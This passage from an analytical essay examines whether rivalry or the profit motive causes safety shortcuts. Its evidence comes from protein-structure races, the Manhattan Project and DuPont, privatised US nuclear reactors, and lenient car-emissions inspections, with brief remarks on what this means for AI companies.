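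The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the result is significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with those in the lead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

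This experiment cannot separate profit from rivalry, because every participant had a rival and played for the same money. Fernández Domingos and Han list the fixed competitive structure among the study's limitations, but they also suggest that policy should concentrate on reducing competitive pressure. The experiment cannot show whether that would work, because no participant faced less competitive pressure than the others. A person playing alone would also have earned 1.4 units more per round by choosing Unsafe, and might have chosen it for that reason. Separating the two causes would require one group to play alone for the same money and another to play against a rival for no prize, as Sheremeta's students did.

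### What it means to be scooped

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. A scientist first grows crystals of the protein, which takes a lot of trial and error. She then fires X-rays at the crystals and uses the resulting pattern to model where the atoms are. She can improve the model by growing better crystals or by spending longer fitting it to the data, and she largely decides when to stop. Before publishing, she deposits the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that keeps it hidden until about the time the paper appears.

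A researcher is scooped when another team publishes the same structure first. There is usually one right answer, so a second paper mostly confirms the first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, contrast this with a patent race, in which inventors compete for profits. Scientists compete for publication in good journals, citations and the recognition of their peers.

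Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which a second team had already deposited its protein structure when the first team's came out. The scooped papers received 21% fewer citations, but the races were far from winner-take-all, since the losing paper still got 44% of the pair's total citations.

Structural biologists think being scooped is much more likely and more damaging than it is. When Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, they put the chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it at 27%, while the archive of protein structures suggests about 3%. They also expected a scooped paper to lose 59% of its citations. Scientists who overestimate these risks will hurry more than the real race justifies, and better information might slow them down without any change to the prize or the number of rivals.

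### How Hill and Stein measured the rush

In a companion paper, Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, asked whether this competition makes the science worse. They started with a model in which a scientist chooses m, the time she spends on a project after starting it. The project is worth

**e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × (expected share of the credit)**

Here P is the project's potential, the acclaim it would bring if done perfectly, and Q(m) is the quality of the work, which improves with time. The first term, e^(−rm), reflects a preference for getting credit sooner. The expected share of the credit falls as m rises, because a rival may publish first.

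P multiplies everything else in the formula, so doubling it doubles both the gain from hurrying and the loss from doing poor work, and the best choice of m stays the same. A more important project therefore makes a scientist rush only because it attracts more rivals. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a larger prize makes the players more reckless even if their number stays the same, because they are risking their survival, and its value does not rise with the prize.

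To test the model, Hill and Stein needed to measure four things for each of 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

- **Potential.** They predicted how many citations a structure would receive in its first three years, using only facts that scientists would have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions account for about 18% of the variation in how highly the papers actually ranked.
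- **Competition.** They counted a structure as part of a race if a second team had deposited the same structure before the first team's became public. This misses rivals who gave up earlier.
- **Speed.** They measured the time from the X-ray experiment to the deposit. This leaves out the growing of the crystals, which can take longest.
- **Quality.** They combined three technical scores: how fine the detail is, how well the model fits data that the scientist had set aside, and how many of the protein's bond angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists cannot exaggerate them.

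Structures at the 90th percentile of potential had about a 10% chance of a race, compared with about 6% for those at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the high-potential structures two and a half months sooner, on a project that would otherwise take about 1.8 years from experiment to deposit. The quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, so scientists had solved the most important proteins least well.

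When Hill and Stein compared structures from the same laboratory head, the quality gap was still about half a standard deviation, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because careless scientists choose fashionable proteins. The difference in speed, however, was no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of how hard it is to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Important proteins might still be harder in ways that size doesn't capture, so Hill and Stein looked for scientists who worked on similar proteins but had less reason to hurry.

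### Scientists with less reason to be first

Hill and Stein used structural genomics groups as a comparison. These were publicly funded teams that were meant to solve a wide variety of proteins and make the results available to everyone. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so being first to publish mattered much less to them. If quality falls for important proteins only because they are harder to solve, it should fall just as steeply for these groups as for everyone else. The table shows the change from a low-potential to a high-potential protein, calculated from Hill and Stein's regressions.

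| | Structural genomics groups | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| **Time from experiment to deposit** | About 2 months longer | About 2.5 months shorter |
| **Quality (standard deviations)** | 0.26 lower | 0.65 lower |

For unimportant proteins, the two kinds of laboratory did work of about the same quality. The difference in quality grew as the proteins became more important and more competitive. The genomics groups spent more time on important proteins, while the other laboratories spent less. Hill and Stein attribute the quality difference of about 0.4 standard deviations to competition, and they consider this estimate cautious because the genomics groups probably cared a little about publishing first too.

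The genomics groups were more than a year faster on average, partly because they often did not write a paper. So working quickly did not in itself make their structures poor. Their proteins were also smaller and less studied on average, and the comparison is valid only if hidden difficulty rises with importance at the same rate in both groups.

This pattern fits the interaction that the race models predict, but it is not a clean test because the important proteins both offered more credit and attracted more rivals. The comparison also does not fully exclude profit, since some of the other laboratories belonged to companies.

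A survey experiment comes closer to changing only the rivalry. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had preliminary results for a project. They told some that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and told the others that this was unlikely. Those told to expect a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned less checking before submission, such as repeating key experiments, but the reduction was only 3.4% on a combined index. It was between 5% and 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones.

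Hill and Stein found similar results when they extended the survey to other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and collected 8,237 responses. The project was imaginary, fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, and people may not like to admit that they would skip checks. But nobody offered the scientists money for finishing first, and a rival alone cut their timetable by about a third.

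### What the haste cost

About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were not detailed enough for designing drugs, according to a common rule of thumb. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with new crystals, and the first improvement took three years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, compared with about $3 billion for the Human Genome Project.

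These shortcuts reduced quality rather than safety. An imprecise protein structure delays other people's work but does not injure anyone, and the scientist bears some of the damage because poor work earns less credit. Scientists might be more careful if their mistakes could kill people, or less careful if the harm fell entirely on strangers. The protein data cannot be used to test either possibility, but they show that people will drop precautions to beat a rival when the main prize is recognition.

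In the early days of structural biology, a team that had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and other teams would usually leave that protein alone, which let the first team take its time. This custom removed competition at the stage where haste did the most damage, without reducing the credit for solving the structure. It broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and structural biologists now tend to keep their projects secret.

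Some journals have instead tried to reduce the advantage of publishing first. *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have promised not to count it against a paper if a rival published the same result shortly before. This works like a windfall clause, except that the editors share credit rather than money.

### Whether credit is just deferred income

Someone who believes that racing is always about money can object that scientists are eventually paid for credit. Hill and Stein observe that credit builds reputations, which then bring grants, promotions and prizes. Their figures also support the objection. In the years after being scooped, scientists receive 20% fewer citations to their new work, with a loss of 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. A young biologist may therefore rush a paper to help secure her next contract.

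The comparison with the structural genomics groups shows that the reward for being first matters. It doesn't show whether scientists want that reward for its own sake or for the salary it leads to, because members of these groups had both less glory and less income at stake.

One reply is that a salary is not a profit, because it does not go to an organisation's owners. A university has no shareholders, and it spends research grants on research. If "profit" included anything that eventually helps somebody earn a living, the genomics scientists who drew salaries for working carefully would also have been seeking profit, as would soldiers, civil servants and safety inspectors. Profit could not then explain why some scientists rushed their structures and others worked carefully, and no evidence could count against the claim that people race only for profit.

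This reply refutes the broad version of the objection but not a narrower one, that scientists would rush much less if their own income did not depend on being first. Researchers could test this by comparing scientists on short contracts with those in permanent posts who are close to retirement. If the second group rushed just as much, income would be a poor explanation.

Until somebody does this, there are only hints. Sheremeta's students, who had $2 each, competed anonymously for no prize, so winning could not advance their careers. Charles Darwin had a private income and no academic post to protect, yet he was distraught when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript containing much the same theory of evolution. Darwin also complained that naming species after whoever first described them put "a premium on hasty and careless work". These two cases are weak evidence, but the behaviour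 in both is difficult to explain as a way of earning money.

The narrower objection, that researchers hurry because their salaries depend on being first, matters less than it first appears for deciding what to do about AI companies. Even if it is right, turning a company into a nonprofit would only stop profits going to shareholders. The researchers' salaries and reputations could still depend on beating a rival laboratory.

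## The atomic bomb project: a race run for a fee of one dollar

The builders of the first atomic bombs risked far more than the structural biologists, who could do little worse by hurrying than publish a poor structure. The company that made the plutonium for the bombs did so for a fee of one dollar. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, believed they were racing Germany, but they kept going after they learned that Germany had no bomb on the way. The project therefore also gives some idea of what happens when the rival disappears.

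### Why DuPont worked for a dollar

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in a nuclear reactor when uranium atoms absorb neutrons released by other uranium atoms as they split. In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, wanted the chemical company DuPont to build and run the reactors and the plants that would extract the plutonium.

DuPont did not want the job because critics had called it a merchant of death for selling munitions in the First World War, and its managers feared earning the name again. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes how Groves persuaded the company by appealing to its patriotism and telling it that the President wanted the work done. According to extracts from Groves's memoir in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, DuPont's president asked for no profit and no patent rights, and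 the contract included a one-dollar fee only for "purely legal reasons". DuPont received 67 cents of that dollar because it finished early.

The government paid all of DuPont's costs, including salaries at the company's own rates, which were 1.5 to 2.5 times what government engineers earned. It also covered any losses and took responsibility for the unusual hazards of the work.

DuPont might still have hoped to profit later. Eugene Wigner, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, accused it of trying to monopolise the nuclear industry. Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, told him this was false, and DuPont's behaviour supports Compton. The company had given up the patents, it argued against putting much effort into other kinds of reactor, and it left the plutonium works soon after the war. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that when the government later asked it to build another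 atomic plant, it reluctantly accepted the same terms. A good reputation is worth money to a chemical company, so commercial motives may have played some part. But delivering the plutonium a month sooner would not have earned DuPont's owners any more money.

However, the contract removed DuPont's liability as well as its profit, because the government had agreed to pay for harm the company caused. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm is careful only to the extent that it pays for such harm itself. If DuPont cut corners, the reason could have been the race or its freedom from liability.

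### What the project skipped

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told Groves to save even a single day wherever he could. Anyone who saw something that might delay the project by a day was supposed to telephone Groves directly.

The biggest shortcut was to build the plutonium plants before anyone had shown that the process would work on a large scale. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the world's first reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a football field in Chicago. It ran for less than five minutes. One physicist stood by with an axe to cut the rope that held up an emergency control rod, and three more waited above the stack with jugs of liquid that would stop the reaction.

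Two weeks later, DuPont's executive committee agreed to design, build and operate the full-scale works, which went up at Hanford in Washington state. Engineers designed its first reactor, B Reactor, for more than a million times the power of Fermi's. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, they had no time for another pilot plant or for rigorous tests of their solutions. A pilot reactor called X-10 did start up in Tennessee in late 1943, but construction at Hanford was already under way. X-10 also used air for cooling instead of water, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *B Reactor* gives its initial design output as 1,000 kilowatts, compared with 250,000 for B Reactor. X-10's most urgent purpose was to supply a little plutonium for experiments.

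DuPont and the army chose the Hanford site just as quickly. They drew up eight requirements, picked twenty possible sites from maps, visited or flew over five of them around Christmas 1942, and had a recommendation by 2 January. This haste did not make the site dangerous, because the requirements ruled out any town of a thousand people within twenty miles of the reactors, and the government acquired an area half the size of Rhode Island. Later American planners never put so much empty land around a commercial reactor.

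The army skipped consultation. It told about 1,500 residents that the government had acquired their land, and gave landowners 30 to 90 days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. It did not tell the residents, the state government or the state's members of Congress what the land was for.

DuPont sometimes gave up time for safety. The X-10 reactor was originally planned for a forest twenty miles from the centre of Chicago, but 8,750 people lived within five miles of the site, and a bad accident could have spread lethal radiation that far. DuPont moved the reactor to Tennessee, although this left two fewer months to test the extraction process before Hanford opened.

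The engineers were less strict about radioactive releases. Water from the Columbia River cooled the reactors and carried some radioactive material back into the river. Before construction began, Crawford Greenewalt, who managed the work for DuPont, considered the effects on drinking water, bathers and fish. He addressed these by holding the water in basins for several hours, so that some of the radioactivity could decay, and then diluting it. The plants that extracted the plutonium also released radioactive iodine into the air, especially in the first few years.

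Extraction also left a highly radioactive liquid, which workers stored in underground tanks. The tanks were temporary, and the wartime managers left others to find a permanent solution. Tens of millions of gallons of waste are still at Hanford today. But the race with Germany can explain only the first tanks, because Hanford's later managers kept building tanks with a single steel wall until the 1960s, long after Germany had ceased to be a rival.

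### The spare channels in B Reactor

The first design for B Reactor had 1,500 channels for uranium fuel. George Graves and his colleague Babcock, both of DuPont, feared that these would be too few to reach full power and proposed 2,004. The shield blocks through which workers would load the fuel were about to leave for Hanford, so the change meant a delay. Babcock recalled, in an account published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that "the lost time was acceptable". The Chicago physicists objected that such caution only slowed the work. Graves's colleagues teased him with a poem in which he roars at them to "give it stuff to spare" in case the physicists have miscalculated.

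A chain reaction continues only if the neutrons from each split atom go on to split at least one more atom on average. Some of the fragments of split uranium turn into xenon-135 after a few hours, and this gas absorbs neutrons extremely well. A reactor can therefore start normally and then shut down as the xenon builds up.

Operators started B Reactor on 26 September 1944 and raised it to 9 megawatts, but the reaction then faded until it stopped. Xenon-135 was absorbing neutrons that the reaction needed. Half of any quantity of xenon-135 decays in about nine hours, so the reactor could start again after a wait, but it faded again. It needed more uranium to produce enough neutrons to keep the reaction going despite the xenon. Graves's extra channels provided the space. Workers still had to connect about 400 of them to the cooling water, and B Reactor reached full power only on 4 February 1945,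 with 2,002 channels in use. Greenewalt calls the extra capacity "the thing that saved us" in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room*.

Nobody had noticed the problem at X-10, because temperature changes masked the effect there. Building Hanford without a realistic pilot plant was therefore a gamble that nearly failed. It succeeded because DuPont had insisted on a margin for error.

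The spare channels reduced the risk of ending up with no plutonium. A reactor that did not work would have been useless however early it was ready, so this precaution helped the project to win. Better waste tanks would not have helped, because a leak decades later could not delay a bomb in 1945. Racing created much more pressure to skip precautions like better tanks, which would have taken time and mainly protected other people.

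The company was also less impatient than the scientists. When the project sought an outside opinion on the pace of construction, Fermi and Wigner complained that DuPont's engineers were following their specifications too strictly. Both physicists were from Europe, and Wigner in particular was terrified that Germany would get the bomb first. The hurry came mainly from people who feared Germany. DuPont's caution suggests that freedom from liability had not made it careless, perhaps because its engineers kept habits learned in dangerous chemical plants.

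### Whether the bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, went to tell Compton that his group had realised a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to make the nuclei of light atoms fuse, as they do in the sun. If nitrogen in the air began to fuse and released enough energy to keep the process going, the explosion could spread through the entire atmosphere. Compton wrote in his memoir that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

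In 1946, after the first explosions, three of the project's physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, set out the calculation in full. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to hot air with the energy it would lose as radiation. The fire could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Wherever they were unsure of a figure, they chose the more dangerous one, and the loss was still greater at every temperature. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could have produced them. They still recommended more research because the argument was complicated and the measurements were poor.

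Hans Bethe, who led the theory group at Los Alamos, was much more confident. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's early calculations and never believed in the danger. Bethe (1946) explained that the air around an atomic bomb reaches about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of a typical star. Even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions in water or air would release energy too slowly by a factor of at least 10²⁶.

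The best-known part of the story is the least reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about "three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Many of the remarks that Buck attributed to Compton match his memoir almost word for word, which, according to Nautilus, raises doubt about how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and later wrote that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. He had been a little more guarded just after the war, when he told a Senate committee that it was "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Later writers have also garbled the number; Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity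 and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million. Polborn, whose model of racing opens with this history, calls such a precise bound "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right theory.

The episode is therefore poor evidence that racing made the scientists reckless, because they found a possible catastrophe and checked whether it could happen. But the check took only some of a few physicists' time and held up nobody else, and the catastrophe would have killed the scientists and their families too. We don't know what they would have done if the check had required a year's delay while they still feared a German bomb.

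### After the rival disappeared

Germany was never close to building an atomic bomb. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, conclude that it did not even start a bomb programme. German scientists never worked out how a bomb would function, and their wartime nuclear research cost an estimated 10 million marks, compared with $2 billion for the Manhattan Project.

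In 1942 two physicists working on the British side, Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls, surveyed recent German journals and found little to alarm them. But dull papers could have been published to mislead Germany's rivals, a possibility Oppenheimer raised about one German paper in March 1944. Houghton notes in a dissertation on the subject that American intelligence had believed the German project was well ahead. So for most of the project, the Americans were hurrying to beat a largely imaginary competitor.

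In November 1944 an American intelligence mission reached the University of Strasbourg, where Germany had placed some of its nuclear scientists. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, read their papers and concluded that Germany "had no atom bomb and was not likely to have one" within a reasonable time. Germany surrendered in May 1945.

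The project did not slow down. Hanford started its third reactor in February 1945, scientists tested a plutonium bomb in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Oppenheimer later testified that Los Alamos had never worked harder than after the German surrender. Groves said the pace had not changed, because the work had been urgent from the start.

Historians offer several compatible explanations. The United States was still at war with Japan. Two weeks before Germany's surrender, Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the bomb should win the war "more quickly with a saving in American lives and treasure". The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, argues that the aim had gradually shifted from deterring Germany to striking first, as attention moved from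 Germany to Japan.

The Soviet Union was another reason. Groves also wrote in his memorandum that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

Other explanations concern the project itself. Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 it had become so large and expensive that its momentum made stopping unthinkable. Its leaders also had to justify the cost. James Byrnes, a senior adviser, warned President Roosevelt in March 1945 that the project would face a relentless investigation if it failed. But stopping was possible. Kenneth Nichols, one of Groves's senior officers, says in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview, Part 3* that the project always kept enough money to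 close itself down.

Rotblat joined the project because he feared a German bomb, and he left at the end of 1944 after learning that there would not be one. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. Before he left, he asked others why they were staying. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped that it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should end but feared that leaving would harm their careers. Rotblat no longer had a reason to build the bomb once Germany was not a rival, but most of his colleagues had other reasons or soon found them.

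### A race or a deadline

Curiosity, momentum and embarrassment about the cost can explain why the project continued, but they don't fully explain its speed. The war with Japan explains that better. Japan had no prospect of an atomic bomb, so the Americans were not racing it to build one. But people were dying every day of the war, which made an early bomb valuable even if no other country was building one. The Soviet Union was a real but more distant rival, and it did not test a bomb until 1949.

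This makes the earlier shortcuts harder to interpret. The United States had been at war with Japan since December 1941, before DuPont joined the project, so DuPont worked under a wartime deadline from the start. Without the fear of Germany, the project might have started much later or not at all. Once it had started, the war alone might have led Groves to build the reactors before testing the process properly.

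The evidence about profit is clearer. The government set the pace and DuPont's owners had nothing to gain from speed, yet the project still took large risks to save time. Shortcuts therefore do not require a profit motive, which is a problem for anyone who supports a government AI project mainly because they expect it to be less hasty than companies.

The bomb project doesn't show that rivalry alone is enough to cause risk-taking. In the race models, the pressure to hurry depends on the size of the prize as well as on the rivalry, and few prizes are larger than victory in a world war. Secrecy also prevented the usual objections. Hanford's neighbours didn't know about the reactor, so they couldn't protest against it, and hardly anyone in Congress knew enough to ask questions. By the 1980s, a production reactor that had taken two years in wartime would have taken at least ten, partly because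 planners had to go through public reviews that Groves had avoided. With the same rival but no war and no secrecy, the project would probably have taken fewer risks.

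## Changing one factor at a time: nuclear reactors and car inspections

The race to build the atomic bomb took place during a world war, in secret and without liability, so it is hard to say how much of the risk-taking rivalry caused. Two other American industries come closer to showing the effect of each factor separately. When electricity companies sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors around 2000, the new owners had a stronger profit motive but nobody to race. The garages that test car emissions in New York all seek profit, but some have many more rivals nearby than others.

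### Reactors for sale

Before the sales, the reactors belonged to utilities. Regulators set their prices to cover costs plus a return, so the utilities gained little by running their reactors better. The buyers were independent power companies, which sold electricity at wholesale market prices. Some policymakers feared that these companies would neglect safety, while others expected them to manage the reactors better.

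Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested these predictions with a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing the sold reactors before and after their sale would not be enough, because safety might have been improving everywhere. But utilities kept the other half of the reactors, and these show roughly what would have happened without a sale. Here is an example with invented numbers of unsafe events per year:

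| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sold reactors** | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| **Unsold reactors** | 9 | 7 | −2 |

The sold reactors improved by 4, but the unsold ones improved by 2 over the same years, so the estimated effect of the sale is an improvement of 2. The method assumes that, without the sales, both groups would have changed by the same amount. They do not have to be equally safe at the start.

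Hausman used four measures of safety: unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction (known as initiating events), fires, the regulator's more serious enforcement actions, and the radiation that workers received. She adjusted for differences between the reactors, such as their size and technology. On all four measures, the sold reactors improved compared with the unsold ones. The estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare, but they still showed improvement when she varied the method.

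The sold reactors also ran more. According to Hausman, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, confirmed the increase with more years of data. A reactor that runs more has more opportunities to malfunction, so one might have expected more unsafe events even if the new owners were as careful as the old ones.

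The evidence that safety improved is weaker than the evidence that it did not get worse. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller and was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even their analysis found no sign that the sales made reactors more dangerous, although data this noisy could hide a small deterioration.

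### When a fault costs the owner money

Hausman's explanation is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run, so historically they made large operating profits in markets where the price depended on coal or gas plants. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, each day of shutdown would cost the owner $960,000 in sales and save very little. A profit-seeking owner therefore has a good reason to find a worn pump before it fails.

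Hausman stresses that her explanation requires a regulator strong enough to close a reactor it considers unsafe, and that the result might not hold under weaker rules. Under such a regulator, the owner's profit is a safety-dependent prize, like a vaccine maker's, except that the owner can lose it at any time. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) gives some further evidence that regulators matter. It found that reactors that had longer reviews before being licensed to operate later had lower rates of reportable safety events, even after adjusting for many other differences.

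The owner has much less reason to prevent harm that it will not pay for. American law limits a nuclear company's liability for a catastrophic accident. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, and the owner would bear $10 billion of it. A precaution that reduced the yearly chance of the accident by one in 100,000 would be worth $1 million a year to society but only $100,000 to the owner. If the precaution cost $500,000 a year, an owner who cared only about profit would not buy it.

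Hausman's data cannot show whether owners skipped precautions that matter only in a disaster. She assumes that reactors with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a disaster, which is reasonable if poor maintenance causes both. But the assumption would not hold for these precautions. A ferry company with no rivals would maintain its engine, because a broken-down boat earns no fares, but it might still not replace its old life rafts. The engineers at Hanford made a similar distinction when they added spare channels to a reactor because it had to work, but put its waste in temporary tanks.

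Wanting profit can make a company cautious, but only while it expects to keep earning. Hausman also warns that an owner who expects to close a reactor soon may skip repairs, because few future profits are left to protect. In Gan's model of AI labs, a lab is likewise less careful when it has a less valuable business to lose.

### What else changed with the sales

The sales strengthened the profit motive, but they also concentrated ownership. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, a digest from the NBER, an American economics research organisation, describes deregulation and consolidation as happening together. A company that owns many reactors can move experienced staff between them and apply lessons from mistakes at one to the others, so some of the improvement may have come from the owners' size rather than from a stronger profit motive.

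Plants can also become more reliable without private owners. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites a study of Indian states that moved their coal-fired power plants into separate state-owned companies with more independence. Forced outages fell by 25%.

The sales also exposed the reactors to competition, though not to a race. A working reactor is so cheap to run that it can usually sell all its electricity, and its owner gains nothing by finishing a repair before another reactor's owner does. If the new owners had wanted to compromise safety to save time, it would have been to avoid losing money during a shutdown, not to beat a rival. The sales are therefore a fairly good test of whether a stronger profit motive causes shortcuts without a race. The stronger motive apparently did not cause shortcuts in the everyday running of these reactors.

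### Garages that sell a pass

New York requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private businesses, mostly garages, to carry it out. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million of these tests, conducted at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They asked whether stations with more competitors were more willing to pass cars that should have failed.

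A false pass saves the driver a repair bill but harms everyone who breathes the exhaust. The state sets the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a station can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can by being lenient. The test fee is small, but a loyal customer also brings repair work, which comes to more than $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. A garage that fails a car in order to sell the repair may lose the work, because the driver can take the car elsewhere for a second test.

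Bennett and colleagues counted the other stations within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each station. The average station had 1.6 of these rivals. The researchers compared pass rates after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area and year of the test. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so an extra rival turned slightly more than one failure in a hundred into a pass. The first rival had about three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising until a station had five or six rivals.

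Stations with more rivals nearby might simply test cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes just before the test, but this also resets several indicators that become ready again only after a lot of driving. The rules allowed two unready indicators in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, so cheating was easier with the older cars. An extra rival raised the older cars' pass rate by 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on the newer cars' pass rate. Cleaner cars are unlikely to explain this difference.

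The effect was also absent for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations when they have a choice. It was strongest at new stations, 40% of which stopped testing within a year. Without a rival nearby, a new station was stricter than an established one, but its pass rate rose about four times as fast with each additional rival. So the new stations seem to have become lenient because they needed customers and could not discount the fixed price, not because their owners were unusually dishonest.

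A further comparison used 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments, universities and utilities. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional station nearby. Being close to other stations therefore does not always raise pass rates. But the fall is unexplained, and it suggests that crowded areas differ in ways the adjustments missed.

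### How much of the cheating came from rivals

Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years if no station had faced a competitor within 0.2 miles. They also cite studies of older tailpipe tests, which found that stations passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. If the 20% rate applied to the newer tests, the data would include nearly half a million wrongful passes, and nearby rivals would account for less than a tenth of them.

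The New York data show that additional rivals nearby affect how honest a station is, but not how honest it would be if it had the whole state to itself. Drivers can travel much further than two city blocks, so a station with no neighbours still has rivals. The remaining dishonesty therefore can't all be attributed to profit-seeking without competition.

Bennett and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot be certain about cause and effect, because businesses choose where to open. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, deal with part of this problem by tracking individual Swedish inspection stations as competitors opened around them. A single, partly state-owned company had a monopoly on car inspections in Sweden until July 2010, when the country let private firms compete. By August 2015, the number of stations had grown from about 190 to 422.

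Sweden had tried to remove New York's temptations by barring stations from doing repairs or selling parts and letting them compete on price. Competition still made them more lenient. In the version of the study in Habte's *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (2018), an extra competitor raised the pass rate by between 0.43 and 0.86 percentage points. About 29% of cars failed, so this turned roughly 1.5% to 3% of failures into passes. If people in places that gained stations were also buying newer cars, some of these passes would have been deserved. But the result suggests that competition can make stations more lenient even without New York's repair business and fixed prices. The inspection fee alone may be enough to make a station afraid of losing a customer.

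### Competition instead of greed

Before either study, Shleifer (2004) made the general argument, in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has helped to spread. His examples were child labour, corruption, high executive pay, misleading company accounts and money-making activities at universities.

Suppose the owner of a shoe factory earns $100,000 a year. She could earn another $30,000 by employing children, but she can afford to refuse and does. Then a competitor hires children and lowers its prices. She has to match those prices, and her income falls to $40,000. She is no greedier than before, and refusing still costs her $30,000, but this is now over 40% of what she could earn, up from less than a quarter, so she may give in. If her income had fallen further, she might have had to close, leaving the market to owners willing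 to employ children.

This argument depends on four conditions. The misconduct must save money or attract customers, and the benefit must put pressure on competitors, usually through lower prices. The owner must also be willing to give up more money to behave ethically when she is richer. Finally, any punishment by the law or the public must be too small to cancel the gain. The reactors fail the first condition whenever poor maintenance leads to a costly shutdown. New York's garages could not cut the price of a test, but the argument still applies because a strict garage loses customers and income to a lenient one.

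Shleifer was sceptical of relying on persuasion where competition is intense. A campaign may convince Nike not to use child labour, because people pay extra for its name and it can afford to be ethical, but a small supplier with no profit to spare may not survive if it does the same. He expected regulation to be difficult too, especially where governments are weak. He was more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour.

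There are good reasons to doubt that competition generally has this effect. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) models suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions and finds that intense competition does not make profitable suppliers behave less ethically, though it can lower the standards of nonprofits and unusually ethical suppliers. Competition may also reduce the profit on each customer, and so weaken the incentive to cheat to keep one. New York's fixed inspection fee weakened this restraint, but there was still leniency in Sweden, where inspection firms could set their own prices.

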